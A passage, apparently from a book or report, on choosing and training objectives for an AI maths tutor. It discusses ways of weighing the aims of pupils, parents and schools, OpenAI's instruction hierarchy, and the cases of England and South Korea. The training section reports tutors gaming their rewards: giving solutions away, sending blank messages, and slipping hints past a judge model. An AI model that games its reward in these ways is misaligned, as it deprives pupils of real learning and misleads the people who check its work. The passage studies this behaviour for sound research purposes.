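A school that ranks the claims in strict order compares the designs on the most important claim and uses the next claim only to break a tie. It chooses the inquiry design if flourishing ranks first, the drill design if attainment does, and the parent-directed tutor if parents' wishes do. Gains on lower claims can't justify a loss on the top one, so the school doesn't have to decide how many points of attainment are worth one point of flourishing.

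Under strict priority, a lower aim counts only when options tie on the higher one, and exact ties are rare. If flourishing came first, a tutor that scored 8.1 on it and 1 on attainment would beat the inquiry tutor. John Rawls, who ranked basic liberties strictly above economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought such an order could work only if the claims at the top make definite demands that people can fully meet. Otherwise the lower claims would never be considered. A tutor can fully meet the demand that it never humiliate a pupil, but there is always more it could do to make her life go better. Strict priority therefore makes sense for a few prohibitions, where it works much like a floor.

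### Giving each party its own domain

The school could instead divide the decisions. The government would set the curriculum and safety limits, teachers would choose the lessons, Leah's mother would decide what happens at home after supper, and Leah would choose which problems to start with. Nobody would need to score anything. Each party would decide what it knows most about, and families that disagree about religion or homework could accept the same tutor.

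Someone still has to draw the boundaries, and the hardest disputes are about where to draw them. Caleb's parents see evolution as a matter of faith and therefore theirs to decide, while the school sees it as science.

Decisions in one domain also affect the others. Suppose the school controls homework, Leah's mother controls the rest of the evening, and each sets an hour of mathematics a night. Leah is exhausted, so the school and her mother would both prefer that each set only half an hour. But neither will cut back alone, because the school cares most about this term's topics and her mother cares most about a sixth-form entrance test. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved more generally that if two people each have the final say over even one choice, using that power will in some cases leave everyone with a result they like less than another available one.

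Dividing decisions by domain can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. Leah's current tutor got its objective roughly this way, and it was nobody's job to ask whether the combination was good for her.

The rules work better together than alone. Floors can protect every child's basic interests, domains can settle most daily decisions, and weighted scores can settle the rest, such as which of two acceptable tutors to buy.

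### Whether the scores can be compared, and who should set them

The scores in the table may not be comparable, even though they all run from 0 to 10, because the panel could have used the scale differently. Suppose it had spread out its flourishing scores and given drill 1, inquiry 9 and parent-directed 3. The designs would still rank in the same order on flourishing, but with equal weights inquiry would now win with 19, against 18 for parent-directed and 16 for drill. Spreading out the scores has the same effect as raising the weight on flourishing, without anyone having to defend a higher weight.

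Some philosophers doubt that any scale could fix this. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Drill and inquiry both total 18. If they were equally good, raising inquiry's attainment score from 5 to 6 should make it clearly the better choice. Many people would still hesitate, which suggests that the two were not equally good to begin with. A defender of scoring can answer that people hesitate only because they don't know how each tutor would affect a child. Either way, the school has to buy something. The panel can at least make the choice concrete by asking whether one grade higher in mathematics would be worth two free evenings a week, which is easier to answer than whether 9 for attainment matches 8 for flourishing.

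The columns also overlap. Leah's mother knows that Leah learns nothing after nine o'clock. If the panel uses this to score both flourishing and parental wishes, it counts the same fact twice. Attainment overlaps with flourishing too, since understanding ratios helps Leah as well as the school's results. If parents have authority only as trustees, their wishes on matters that don't benefit the child should have little weight of their own.

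An average score for a whole year group hides how individual pupils fare. An average of 8 for flourishing could mean that most pupils thrive while the few who can't cope with open problems are miserable. A minimum score does little for those pupils unless the school applies it to each group of pupils separately.

The company should not set the weights or floors, because it would be judging its own product. A public body that citizens can vote out should set the floors that protect all children, which fits Gutmann's case for shared authority. A school can set weights within those limits after consulting parents and pupils. It should fix them before anyone sees the scores, so that people argue about what matters instead of choosing weights that favour the tutor they already want. A parent could reasonably raise a floor for her own child, for instance by asking for an earlier bedtime, but should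 not be able to lower one.

### The same dispute at 6, 12 and 16

Suppose Leah's mother wants her to do an hour of test practice every evening, her school thinks half an hour is enough, and Leah would rather play the drums. As Leah grows up, her own judgement of her flourishing should count for more, even though her flourishing is no more important than before. The Convention on the Rights of the Child implies this shift when it refers to a child's evolving capacities.

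At 6, Leah has no idea what an hour of practice might do for her at 16. Her mother decides how to use the evening, and the school decides what the tutor teaches. Leah can pick which activity comes first. If she cries every night when the tablet comes out, that is evidence about how she is doing, even though she can't make an argument out of it. Firm time limits matter most at this age, because six-year-olds are the least able to object when adults ask too much of them.

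At 12 she can explain that the third page of questions is the same as the first and that she still doesn't understand fractions. Both adults should ask her before they decide, and tell her why if they decide against her. She could choose the evenings and the kind of practice. Her mother may still insist on some work on fractions, but they should agree on a date, perhaps half-term, to review the arrangement.

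By 16, Leah should have the final say over voluntary practice at home. Her mother can argue with her or stop paying for a private tutor, and the school can still require the work for her course. Leah may drop her revision and regret it, which is a reason to make sure she knows what is at stake. But she can retake the exam, and a poor grade at 16 is usually easier to put right than a childhood in which she never made a decision that mattered.

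English courts have described parental authority in similar terms. In *Hewer v Bryant* (1970), Lord Denning said that this authority begins as control and shrinks to little more than advice. In the *Gillick* case (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 who understands a medical treatment well enough can consent to it herself. The reasoning in both cases also applies to homework if parents hold their authority as trustees.

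Fixed ages are a poor guide to any particular child, since some 12-year-olds judge better than some 16-year-olds. Testing each child's maturity would be more accurate in principle, but adults might decide that a child was immature whenever she disagreed with them. It is safer to let authority shift to children at known ages by default and to allow a child to take on more of it earlier, starting with decisions she can easily reverse.

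### How a general-purpose model ranks instructions

The company that made Leah's tutor started from a general-purpose model, and the maker of such a model may already have decided whose instructions come first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, uses a strict order that it calls the chain of command:

- Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can override in a conversation.
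- System: further rules from OpenAI, which can vary with the product or with the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from a company that builds a product on the model.
- User: requests from the person typing.
- Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override, as when a request for a realistic pirate permits swearing.

OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, when it separated the fixed rules from those it can vary. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several revisions since then, the latest on 18 August 2026, but none to the order. The order describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document.

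A school has no level of authority of its own. Its wishes have a developer's authority if the tutor's maker adds them to its own instructions, but only a user's authority if a teacher types them into the chat. In the second case, Leah could cancel them with her next message, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level.

Suppose the tutor's maker gives the model the school's instruction to keep to ratio, and Leah asks for help with equivalent fractions. The school's instruction outranks her request. Her interest in understanding fractions has no rank, because only instructions are ranked. It can still affect the reply, because OpenAI wants its models to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, and to set aside an instruction they suspect is a mistake. The school presumably wants pupils to learn ratio, and Leah can't do that without fractions, so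 a model that reads the instruction sensibly could teach her fractions first.

This helps much less when the school means what it wrote. Suppose it tells the tutor to focus on pupils just below the pass mark and keep everyone else busy with easy questions. The instruction is clear and lawful, and it doesn't cause the catastrophic or physical harm that the root rules mainly address. A model that followed the order of priority would probably comply, and Leah would spend the term on questions she could already do.

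OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because those who restrict their users too much should lose them to competitors. But Leah cannot switch to a competitor. Good schools also pay for some restrictions, such as withholding an answer until the pupil has made an attempt. Competition for schools' money therefore reveals little about which restrictions are bad for pupils. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on site, but that commitment covers OpenAI's model and not the usage targets of a company that builds on it.

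In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists the four commitments behind them: put teenagers' safety first, encourage real-world support, treat teens like teens, and be transparent about how the system should behave. In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI went further on relationships and now wants ChatGPT to keep romantic wording out of conversations with teenagers, avoid making them emotionally reliant on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel.

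The teenage version of ChatGPT also divides some authority between parent and child. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, and either the parent or the teenager can choose study hours, during which the system defaults to guiding questions. The announcement does not specify what happens if the two want different hours. The system can steer a teenager who asks for a quick answer towards working it out, so OpenAI has accepted that a young user's request should not always prevail. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares this version with the adult one, where the model's instructions balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. The published categories divide users only at 18, although 13- and 17-year-olds differ greatly in what they can decide for themselves.

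Leah is 12, which is below the age range of the principles. OpenAI also presents them as principles for ChatGPT, so a school buying another company's tutor should ask whether they apply to that tutor. For lessons, OpenAI says educators should remain in control of AI. This means the school decides what happens when its instructions conflict with a pupil's interests, which is reasonable only if someone outside the school can check what it told the tutor to do.

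### What pupils told the English government

England's Department for Education consulted children before it updated its safety standards in January 2026. The consultation, which Davies describes in *Generative AI in Education*, ran from 1 November to 15 December 2025. More than 1,000 pupils from Year 6 to Year 13 (aged about 10 to 18) took part in over 50 workshops of one or two hours at 23 schools and other settings. They learned about AI in education, discussed different tools and voted for the best and worst. They also responded to statements on Pol.is, an online platform for finding where groups agree. The organisers wrote the first ten statements with the department, and pupils added their own.

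The groups agreed almost unanimously that someone should officially check AI tools for safety, accuracy and bias before schools use them, even if schools have to wait for the latest models. A clear majority thought AI tutors should never discuss personal matters such as friendships or family problems. Pupils worried about tools that give answers too quickly, and preferred human teachers and markers even where AI might be faster or fairer. Fifty per cent of groups disagreed that pupils should sometimes have to use AI in class against their wishes, while 39 per cent agreed and 10 per cent were unsure. A notable minority wanted a ban or very limited use.

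Many pupils asked for limits on themselves, including daily time limits and tools that encourage step-by-step learning, which suggests that children don't simply want whatever is easiest. It may be easier to want such limits in a workshop than late in the evening with homework unfinished, but a view that a child has thought through in advance deserves more weight than a request the child makes when tired.

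The workshops seem to have influenced the standards, though the effect is hard to measure. The department's new rule against giving full solutions by default matches the "school mode" that pupils had asked for. But the timeline in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026) also lists expert interviews and a literature review in the same period, and only about five weeks passed between the last workshop and the new standards. Some of the rules may already have been in draft.

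The process gave pupils a say in setting minimum standards, but much less in what a tutor should aim at. A majority can also overlook a child with unusual needs. Most groups wanted tutors to stay out of personal problems, but a pupil with nobody else to talk to might have voted differently. Some Year 6 pupils said that AI "can't get mad at you". Parents did not take part in these workshops, although earlier research for the Department for Education brought together 108 parents and pupils in three parts of England to discuss AI tools and the use of pupils' data.

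Davies wants pupils to have a continuing role in deciding whether particular tools are ready, including whether they add anything to the kind of education that pupils and teachers value. That would give pupils more power than commenting on draft rules, because a panel that included them could reject an AI tutor that met every standard.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government under President Yoon Suk Yeol initially planned to introduce AI digital textbooks nationwide as official textbooks, which schools would have had to adopt. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports that the government responded to some early criticism by holding back the versions for Korean and home economics and delaying those for social studies and science until 2027. The government also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, which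 the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed.

Teachers and parents continued to object, questioning whether schools were ready and whether the software worked. The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed* reports that on 26 December 2024 the National Assembly passed a bill that made the products "educational materials", so that schools would no longer have to adopt them. Breeze in Flow's *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback* reports that the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed the bill, but that the government postponed compulsory adoption and let schools choose.

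The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025 for English, mathematics and computing. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed* reported an adoption rate in the 30 per cent range for the first half of the year. Most schools did not adopt the textbooks once they had a choice. This is some evidence against the mandate but weaker evidence against the software, since a head teacher might reasonably wait while politicians argued about its legal status.

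After the Democratic Party won the presidency in June, the Assembly passed a second bill on 4 August 2025. The bill limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books and excluded learning software that uses AI (Asia News Network, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, 2025). The AI textbooks had held official status for one semester. According to AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, the ruling party drafted and passed the amendment on its own.

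In terms of the four rules, both sides were arguing about domains. Official status gave the decision to the national government, and reclassification moved it to the schools. The Assembly had already voted for that move in December, and a change of president was enough to bring it about. That is how democratic authority is supposed to work, but to win, neither side needed agreement on what the software should achieve for pupils or how to tell whether it had.

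Financial News (2025) reported that publishers had invested about 800 billion won before the reversal and did not know whether they would get it back. Schools that had applied to use the textbooks in the second semester also faced confusion, because the new law removed the textbooks' legal and financial basis. Whether a pupil kept the software could then depend on her school's budget rather than on how much she was learning from it.

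## Turning the chosen aim into something the system can be trained on

South Korea's politicians never had to agree on what the software should achieve for pupils. Suppose Leah's school, her mother and the company do agree that the tutor should help pupils solve ratio problems on their own. The developer then has to turn this aim into a reward that a computer can calculate after every practice conversation. This takes many small decisions, some of which reopen questions the school thought it had settled.

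### Training against a simulated pupil

Developers usually put a second language model in the pupil's place during training. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, describe a run with these steps:

1. The program gives the tutor and the simulated pupil a mathematics problem. The tutor does not get the answer.
2. The two exchange messages until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach a limit of about twenty.
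3. The pupil takes a test, and the program converts the result into one reward for the whole conversation.
4. The program repeats all this 16 times with the same problem. Chance plays some part in every reply, so the 16 conversations differ.
5. The program adjusts the tutor so that replies from the higher-scoring conversations become more likely and replies from the lower-scoring ones less likely.

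A typical run has 100 rounds of 256 conversations, or 25,600 in all, and takes 10 to 12 hours. If the 180 pupils in Leah's year each held one conversation per school day, they would need 142 school days to hold that many, and the tutor would be only partly trained for much of that time.

Because the whole conversation gets a single score, training cannot separate a good question on the second turn from a confusing one on the fifth. Scoring each reply would give more precise feedback. However, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, points out that a tutor can raise these scores more easily than a whole-conversation score without teaching any better.

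The pupil in the ETH Zurich study is a small model that Meta released in 2024. It solves only about 28 per cent of the test problems without help, so it makes real mistakes without being told to act confused. But it does not learn as Leah does, because nothing in the model changes during a lesson. It does better afterwards only because it can reread the conversation. It also cannot later forget the lesson, and it never gets tired or bored.

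Other simulated pupils have similar faults. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research showing that they solved problems at different rates from real pupils and made different kinds of error. Teachers also found them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which tested such models against 2,000 real tutoring conversations, warns that a tutor developed with them is hard to trust until someone has checked the simulated pupils. Adak and colleagues add that the check has to fit the use. A model that correctly predicts which problems children find hard may still respond to a guiding question in a way no child would.

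### Why the test has to use a new problem

An earlier tutor from the same university shows how much the choice of test matters. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tested the pupil, a language model, on the problem it had just discussed, while it could still see the whole conversation. The tutor's reward was the share of correct answers, minus a penalty if any of several judges, also language models, rejected the teaching.

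The easiest way to raise this reward is to tell the pupil the answer. With no penalty, the trained tutor gave the solution away in 89.5 per cent of conversations, and the pupil's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With a penalty of 1.5, the tutor gave it away in 5.4 per cent, and the success rate rose by 21.2 points.

Suppose that a pupil who hears the answer always gets the problem right, while a pupil who gets only guidance is right 60 per cent of the time. Guidance then gets a reward of 0.6, and telling gets 1 minus the penalty, so telling gets the higher reward whenever the penalty is below 0.4. An engineer who sets the penalty in a settings file is choosing a weight, as the school's panel did when it scored three tutors. The engineer cannot work out the right value in advance either. When the researchers raised the penalty from 0.75 to 1.0, the tutor gave away more solutions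 (18.4 per cent, up from 10.6). When they rewarded only the judges' approval in one version, the tutor gave away few solutions, but the pupil's success rate rose by only 7.6 points.

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the pupil must solve a new problem using the same method. If the lesson was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the pupil might have to find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden" before the test, so the pupil can use only what it wrote itself.

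The reward also depends on two pass-or-fail conditions, which a judge model applies to the whole conversation. First, the tutor must say nothing false and leave none of the pupil's mistakes uncorrected. Second, it must not give away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the pupil has made any attempt, even if the tutor phrases it as a question. If a conversation fails either condition, its reward is −0.2, however much the pupil gained.

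The researchers trained versions of their smallest tutor, each with one part missing, to find out what each part did. This tutor, the 4B model, has about four billion adjustable numbers.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Measured gain | Conversations in which it gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No pass-or-fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
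| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The last row is unreliable because 27 per cent of that tutor's messages reached the pupil blank, and a blank message cannot give away the solution. The first two rows matter most. Without the conditions, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, while the measured gain was almost the same. The simulated pupil improved by roughly 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it. The tutor was therefore not penalised for giving the answer, so training did not remove the habit.

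Telling the pupil the answer could still help after the program hid the tutor's words, because the pupil's words stayed visible. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the pupil to repeat it. Other tutors sent empty messages and were rewarded for what the pupil worked out alone.

The pass-or-fail conditions are floors in the sense of the previous section, since no gain within a conversation can make up for failing one. Yet the tutor trained with the complete method gave the solution away in 31 per cent of conversations. Part of the reason may be that training works on averages. Suppose a tutor that drops heavy hints produces a gain of 0.60, but the judge catches it one time in five and gives it a reward of −0.2 instead. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.44, which is higher than that of a careful tutor that always gets 0.30. Including a floor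 in the reward discourages violations, but a developer who wants it to hold for every pupil also has to check the tutor's messages before they are sent.

### What the reward taught the larger tutor

The largest tutor in the study, with 27 billion parameters, did well on outside measures. An independent scoring model preferred its reply to the human teacher's in 89 per cent of cases on one collection of tutoring conversations, up from 82 per cent before training. On a second collection, the figure fell from 84 to 82 per cent. The tutor gave the solution away in 9 per cent of conversations, the same as before training.

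The researchers also classified the tutor's moves in a separate set of conversations with a different simulated pupil. Explaining fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of moves, and supplying answers from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent. Asking the pupil to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent, although justification was not part of the reward. This presumably raised the reward because a pupil who explains a step writes down reasoning that it can reuse in the test. Encouragement stayed at about 2 per cent, since a simulated pupil does not need any.

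The share of tutoring moves that set independent work fell to 0.0 per cent. Setting such work gradually withdraws support, which Prieto and Dimitriadis want built into every tutor. Its benefit comes on later problems, so a reward that ends with a single problem can reflect only its drawbacks.

A school may find it difficult to restore independent work by giving a trained tutor an instruction. When the researchers gave the trained tutor the criteria it would be marked on, its mix of moves hardly changed, whereas the same instruction changed the untrained model a great deal. The deputy head who can redirect Leah's tutor in an afternoon has less room to do so once training has fixed its habits.

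Macina and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The pupil is a language model without a child's working memory, feelings or typical misconceptions, and the tutor may have adapted to the weaknesses of that one model. All the problems are mathematical, and the test problems closely resemble the taught ones. The table compares versions at one model size, with one random starting point (a seed) for each, so a second run might produce somewhat different percentages, though the gap between 31 and 61 per cent is wide enough that it would probably remain. The nearly equal gains are better treated as a warning about this simulated pupil than as a fact about children, who may well learn less from copying than a language model does.

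### How the formula compares one pupil's gain with another's

The gains in the table are normalised gains:

(after − before) / (1 − before)

"Before" and "after" are the shares of test problems the pupil gets right. The formula gives the gain as a share of the possible improvement. Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students, because a class that starts at 80 per cent has less room to improve than one that starts at 40.

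| Pupil | Before | After | Plain gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A stronger classmate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Leah, with a smaller rise | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The classmate, with a smaller rise | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, Leah gains three times as many marks as her classmate, but their scores are the same. In the last two, she gains more than twice as many but scores lower. Adopting the formula therefore means deciding that a mark gained by a strong pupil counts for more, in this case three times as much. That might suit a school that wants its best pupils to reach full mastery. It is an odd choice for a government that wants to narrow the attainment gap, and ministers could approve the tutor without knowing about this weighting.

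The formula has more influence when a developer averages gains over a whole school to choose between two versions of the tutor than when the developer compares several conversations with the same pupil about the same problem, because "1 − before" is the same in all of those conversations.

Macina and colleagues treat losses differently, using the plain difference when the pupil does worse after the lesson. A pupil who goes from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.50 to the tutor's reward, while one who falls from 0.80 to 0.70 subtracts only 0.10. If a style of teaching produced these two results equally often, its average reward would be 0.20 even though pupils' average mark stayed the same. Training would therefore favour that style over a steady one that left every pupil at 0.80. Using plain gains for everyone would remove both effects, but then a tutor could raise its average most easily with pupils who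 have the most room to improve, and strong pupils might get little attention. The school has to decide how much weight to give different pupils' progress before it picks the formula.

### Benefits that arrive after the session

Independent work disappeared from the 27B tutor because of the reward's horizon, the period over which it counts results. Suppose that gradually reducing support makes Leah struggle tonight and lowers her measured gain by 0.05, but adds 0.02 to her gain in each of her next ten sessions. A reward that covers only tonight falls by 0.05, so training removes the practice. Over all eleven sessions, the net effect is −0.05 + 10 × 0.02, or +0.15, and the running total turns positive at the third later session.

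Developers often count later results for less than earlier ones, partly because later results are less certain. If each session counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before it, gradually reducing support is still worthwhile, with a total of about +0.07. At 50 per cent the total is −0.03, so the tutor keeps helping too much. The break-even point is about 72 per cent. This percentage looks like a technical setting, but it determines how much of Leah's later independence the tutor sacrifices for a comfortable evening.

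A longer horizon helps only if the program gets data on the later benefit. If the fading works so well that Leah stops using the tutor after two more sessions, the company's records show a small loss (−0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01). Her eight other gains happen in class, on paper, and the software doesn't record them. To count them, the developer would need results from tests that pupils take without the tutor, including pupils who have stopped using it.

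The simulated pupil would also have to remember what it learned in earlier conversations, or it could not benefit from fading. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a system whose reward combines new learning with long-term retention, which encourages a tutor to go back over old material. The reward also includes the probability that the learner stays engaged, which is sensible for an online course because someone who leaves learns nothing more from it. In a school tutor, this could bring back the company's interest in usage, because a pupil who no longer needs help looks much like one who has given up.

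Longer horizons also make training harder. When more sessions separate a reply from its result, it is harder to tell which reply caused the result, and training needs more conversations. A developer could compromise by rewarding the system over a sequence of several sessions and having the pupil take a test alone at the end. This would still not cover the years over which a mathematics education matters.

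### A reward made of teaching criteria

A developer who cannot wait for results can reward the teaching itself. *PEARL* does this with eight criteria: accuracy, withholding the answer, completeness, a manageable amount of information, guiding questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the pupil and emotional support. A judge model scores the whole conversation on each criterion. A conversation that stops before the teaching is complete gets no points on any of them.

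This reward can include things that a test on one problem doesn't measure, such as encouragement. A developer could also add a ninth criterion for gradually withdrawing help. But somebody has to choose the criteria, define them and decide how much each one counts.

By default the eight criteria have equal weight, but this doesn't give them equal influence on training. The program first rescales each criterion by how much it varies among conversations about the same problem. This stops the most variable score from dominating, but it can also magnify small differences in a criterion that barely varies. Suppose there are eight conversations of equal length, four with correct mathematics (0.9) and four with wrong mathematics (0.1). Seven are equally warm (0.9), one of the correct four is slightly cooler (0.7), and all eight tie on everything else. After rescaling, correct mathematics is worth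 +1 and wrong mathematics −1, while the cooler conversation gets −2.65 for warmth and the others get +0.38. The cooler conversation therefore totals −1.65 and each conversation with wrong mathematics totals −0.62, so training discourages the cooler one more strongly even though its mathematics is correct. The example is extreme, and over many problems such effects would partly even out.

The researchers also had to decide how long conversations should be. Training on the criteria lengthened them from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, since a tutor can always ask another guiding question. Adding a penalty for long conversations brought them down to 6.9 rounds but also lowered the scores for guiding questions and adapting to the pupil. For Leah, who is stuck on problem four at nine in the evening, that penalty may matter more than any of the eight criteria.

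Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK chose the list, drawing on published work about learning. A Google model, Gemini-3-Pro, then scored many conversations, and the researchers trained their judge on 803,000 of these scored examples. Two experienced teachers joined at the end to compare 300 pairs of conversations. The judge agreed with them on 82 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 94.3 per cent when the two conversations differed clearly and 69.3 per cent when they were close. Close cases are common in training because the program compares several attempts by the same tutor at the same problem.

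Teachers who did not know which tutor was which preferred the trained version to the original about two-thirds of the time, so the improvement was not limited to the judge's scores. They also preferred it to two other tutors designed for teaching, by roughly 80 to 20. But they preferred two general models to it, OpenAI's by about 57 to 43 and Google's by about 59 to 41.

Criteria can also reflect a theory of teaching that a school might not share. *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores every turn and sorts help into five levels, from an open question up to a worked example of a similar problem. The program finds the level at which the simulated pupil is most likely to succeed, then rewards the tutor for giving one level less. This is meant to keep the pupil working slightly beyond what is comfortable. But it means the target can never be a worked example, the highest level, so this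 part of the reward penalises worked examples for every pupil, including one like Leah, who may need them for equivalent fractions.

The criteria can also come from real teachers. For *TACT*, a project on English tutoring, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had expert annotators develop 13 strategies, such as hinting and flagging an error, from published research and real lessons. The collection has 260 lessons but only two teachers, whose habits may not suit everyone. Human tutors are also not always a good model. In the conversations that Macina and colleagues used to classify moves, the human tutors told pupils the answer or solved the problem with them in about 29 per cent of their moves.

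The choice of criteria for good teaching matters more because researchers don't routinely check them against learning. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured whether people learned, and one measured transfer or learning that lasted. Many of the 88 never set out to show that anyone learned, but a developer who adopts a published list of criteria will still seldom find evidence that pupils learn more when a tutor scores higher on it.

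### Aims that take years to show

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist C. Kirabo Jackson studied what a short-run score can leave out, using records of ninth-graders (aged 14 and 15) in North Carolina's public schools. He estimated each teacher's effect on test scores and on an index of absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up a grade on time. He adjusted for pupils' earlier results, then looked at how they did later in high school.

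Teachers' effects on behaviour and on test scores were only weakly related, so many teachers who improved behaviour did not raise scores. A teacher's effect on behaviour was a better predictor of high school completion than the teacher's effect on test scores. Using both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with test scores alone.

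Jackson did not assign pupils to teachers at random, although he ran several checks for bias. Some items in his index also depend on adults as well as pupils; for example, a lenient teacher gives higher grades. And the study is about teachers who see a class every day, whereas a tutor that Leah uses in the evening may have much less effect on whether she turns up to school. The same risk still applies to tutors, because a developer who keeps whichever version raises test scores most may discard one that would have done more to keep pupils in education.

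Economists can estimate a programme's late effects early with a surrogate index, which combines several short-run measures into one prediction of a late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method. An analyst first takes an earlier group of people for whom both the short-run measures and the late outcome are known, and works out how the measures predict the outcome. In a new trial, the analyst collects only the short-run measures, predicts each person's late outcome, and compares the average prediction for people who got the programme with the average for those who did not. In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

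Besides a fair trial, the method requires two assumptions, and an AI tutor could violate both. The programme must affect the late outcome only through the measures in the index, and those measures must predict the outcome in the new group as they did in the old one.

Suppose that among past pupils, every extra 10 points on Year 8 homework went with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of passing mathematics at 16. Leah's tutor raises homework marks by 15 points, so the index predicts a 6-percentage-point higher chance of passing. But past pupils did their homework without an AI tutor. If 9 of the 15 points come from the tutor's help and disappear in the exam, the better prediction is 2.4 percentage points. The first assumption fails if the tutor also makes Leah dread mathematics, because she might then drop the subject as soon as she could. An index of homework and test marks would not measure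 that dread.

Using the surrogate index as a reward makes both problems worse, because training reinforces whatever raises the predicted outcome, even if the actual outcome stays the same. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with a more sophisticated proxy. A developer can more safely use the index to compare finished tutors, and correct it as real results come in. The index will still favour outcomes that somebody recorded years ago. School and tax records contain grades and earnings, but very little about whether people have good friends or find their lives absorbing.

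### What to target, what to protect and what to leave alone

The training target should be a measure that is nearly always better when higher and that a tutor cannot easily raise without teaching. For Leah's tutor, the best candidate is how well she solves new ratio problems without help, with some of the tests given several weeks after the lesson. The school should choose the formula for comparing pupils' gains, and training should count results over enough sessions for the benefits of gradually withdrawing help to appear. The developer can use a simulated pupil for the early rounds of training, but should not treat those results as evidence that the tutor has met the target.

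Floors suit outcomes that only need to reach a certain level. The mathematics must be correct, the tutor must wait for a real attempt before showing a solution, and the session must end in time for Leah to sleep. Each group of pupils should also make some minimum progress. The developer can put some of these in the reward as pass-or-fail conditions, but should enforce the important ones outside it too. For example, a session limit works better as a timer than as a penalty in the reward.

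Some measures are most useful when people collect them but keep them out of the reward, because they stop being an independent check once the system is trained on them. These include Leah's opinion of the tutor, her attendance, and how much work she does alone. If her test results rise while she misses more lessons, a teacher can ask why.

Other parts of Leah's education are better left unmeasured. The tutor could count her questions about why an hour has sixty minutes and report a curiosity score, but a pupil who knows about the score may start asking questions to raise it. No one should score her decision about whether to look at the solution to problem four, for the reason Biesta gives, or what she tells a friend about her homework.

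Schools risk neglecting whatever they do not measure, as they do when they drop the class novel to make time for test practice. A school can protect unmeasured aims by setting aside time for them instead of scoring them. For example, it could set aside ten minutes a week for pupils to ask the tutor about anything in mathematics, with the usual safety checks and no marks.

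## Checking whether the objective serves control over the child

A carefully designed reward can still serve somebody other than the pupil. A school that mainly wants quiet classrooms could ask for a tutor that keeps pupils busy, and sincerely describe it as help with concentration. Three questions help to check an objective for this:

- Who gains when the measure rises?
- Can the measure rise while the child is no better off?
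- Would anyone still choose this measure if the other people who gain from it gained nothing?

Suppose the company that makes Leah's tutor offers a classroom version. Its reward is the number of minutes a pupil spends on task, minus five for each disruption, such as talking or leaving her seat. On Monday, Leah quietly copies out a method she doesn't understand for 40 minutes, and the tutor gets a reward of 40. On Tuesday, she grasps equivalent fractions after 15 minutes, turns round twice to argue with Caleb about whether 3/4 and 6/8 are the same number, and then reads a book. The tutor's reward is only 15 − 10 = 5, even though Tuesday's lesson was much better.

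When this measure rises, the teacher has an easier hour, the school looks orderly to visitors and the company can report high usage. That alone is no objection to the measure, since most things that are good for pupils also suit some adult. But as Monday showed, the measure can rise while Leah learns nothing. Suppose the teacher didn't mind noise and the company earned the same however long pupils worked. Nobody would then want Leah to spend 40 minutes on something she could learn in 15, so there would be no reason to reward time on task. A limit on disruption would still make sense, because noise also disturbs the pupils around her. The school should therefore reward what Leah can do without help and keep a separate rule about disturbing others.

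People who like quiet rooms will easily believe they want them for the pupils' sake, so someone with nothing to gain should also answer the three questions. An objective can pass all three and still be bad for Leah if the people who chose it were honestly mistaken about what helps her.

### Conduct, attention, belief and information

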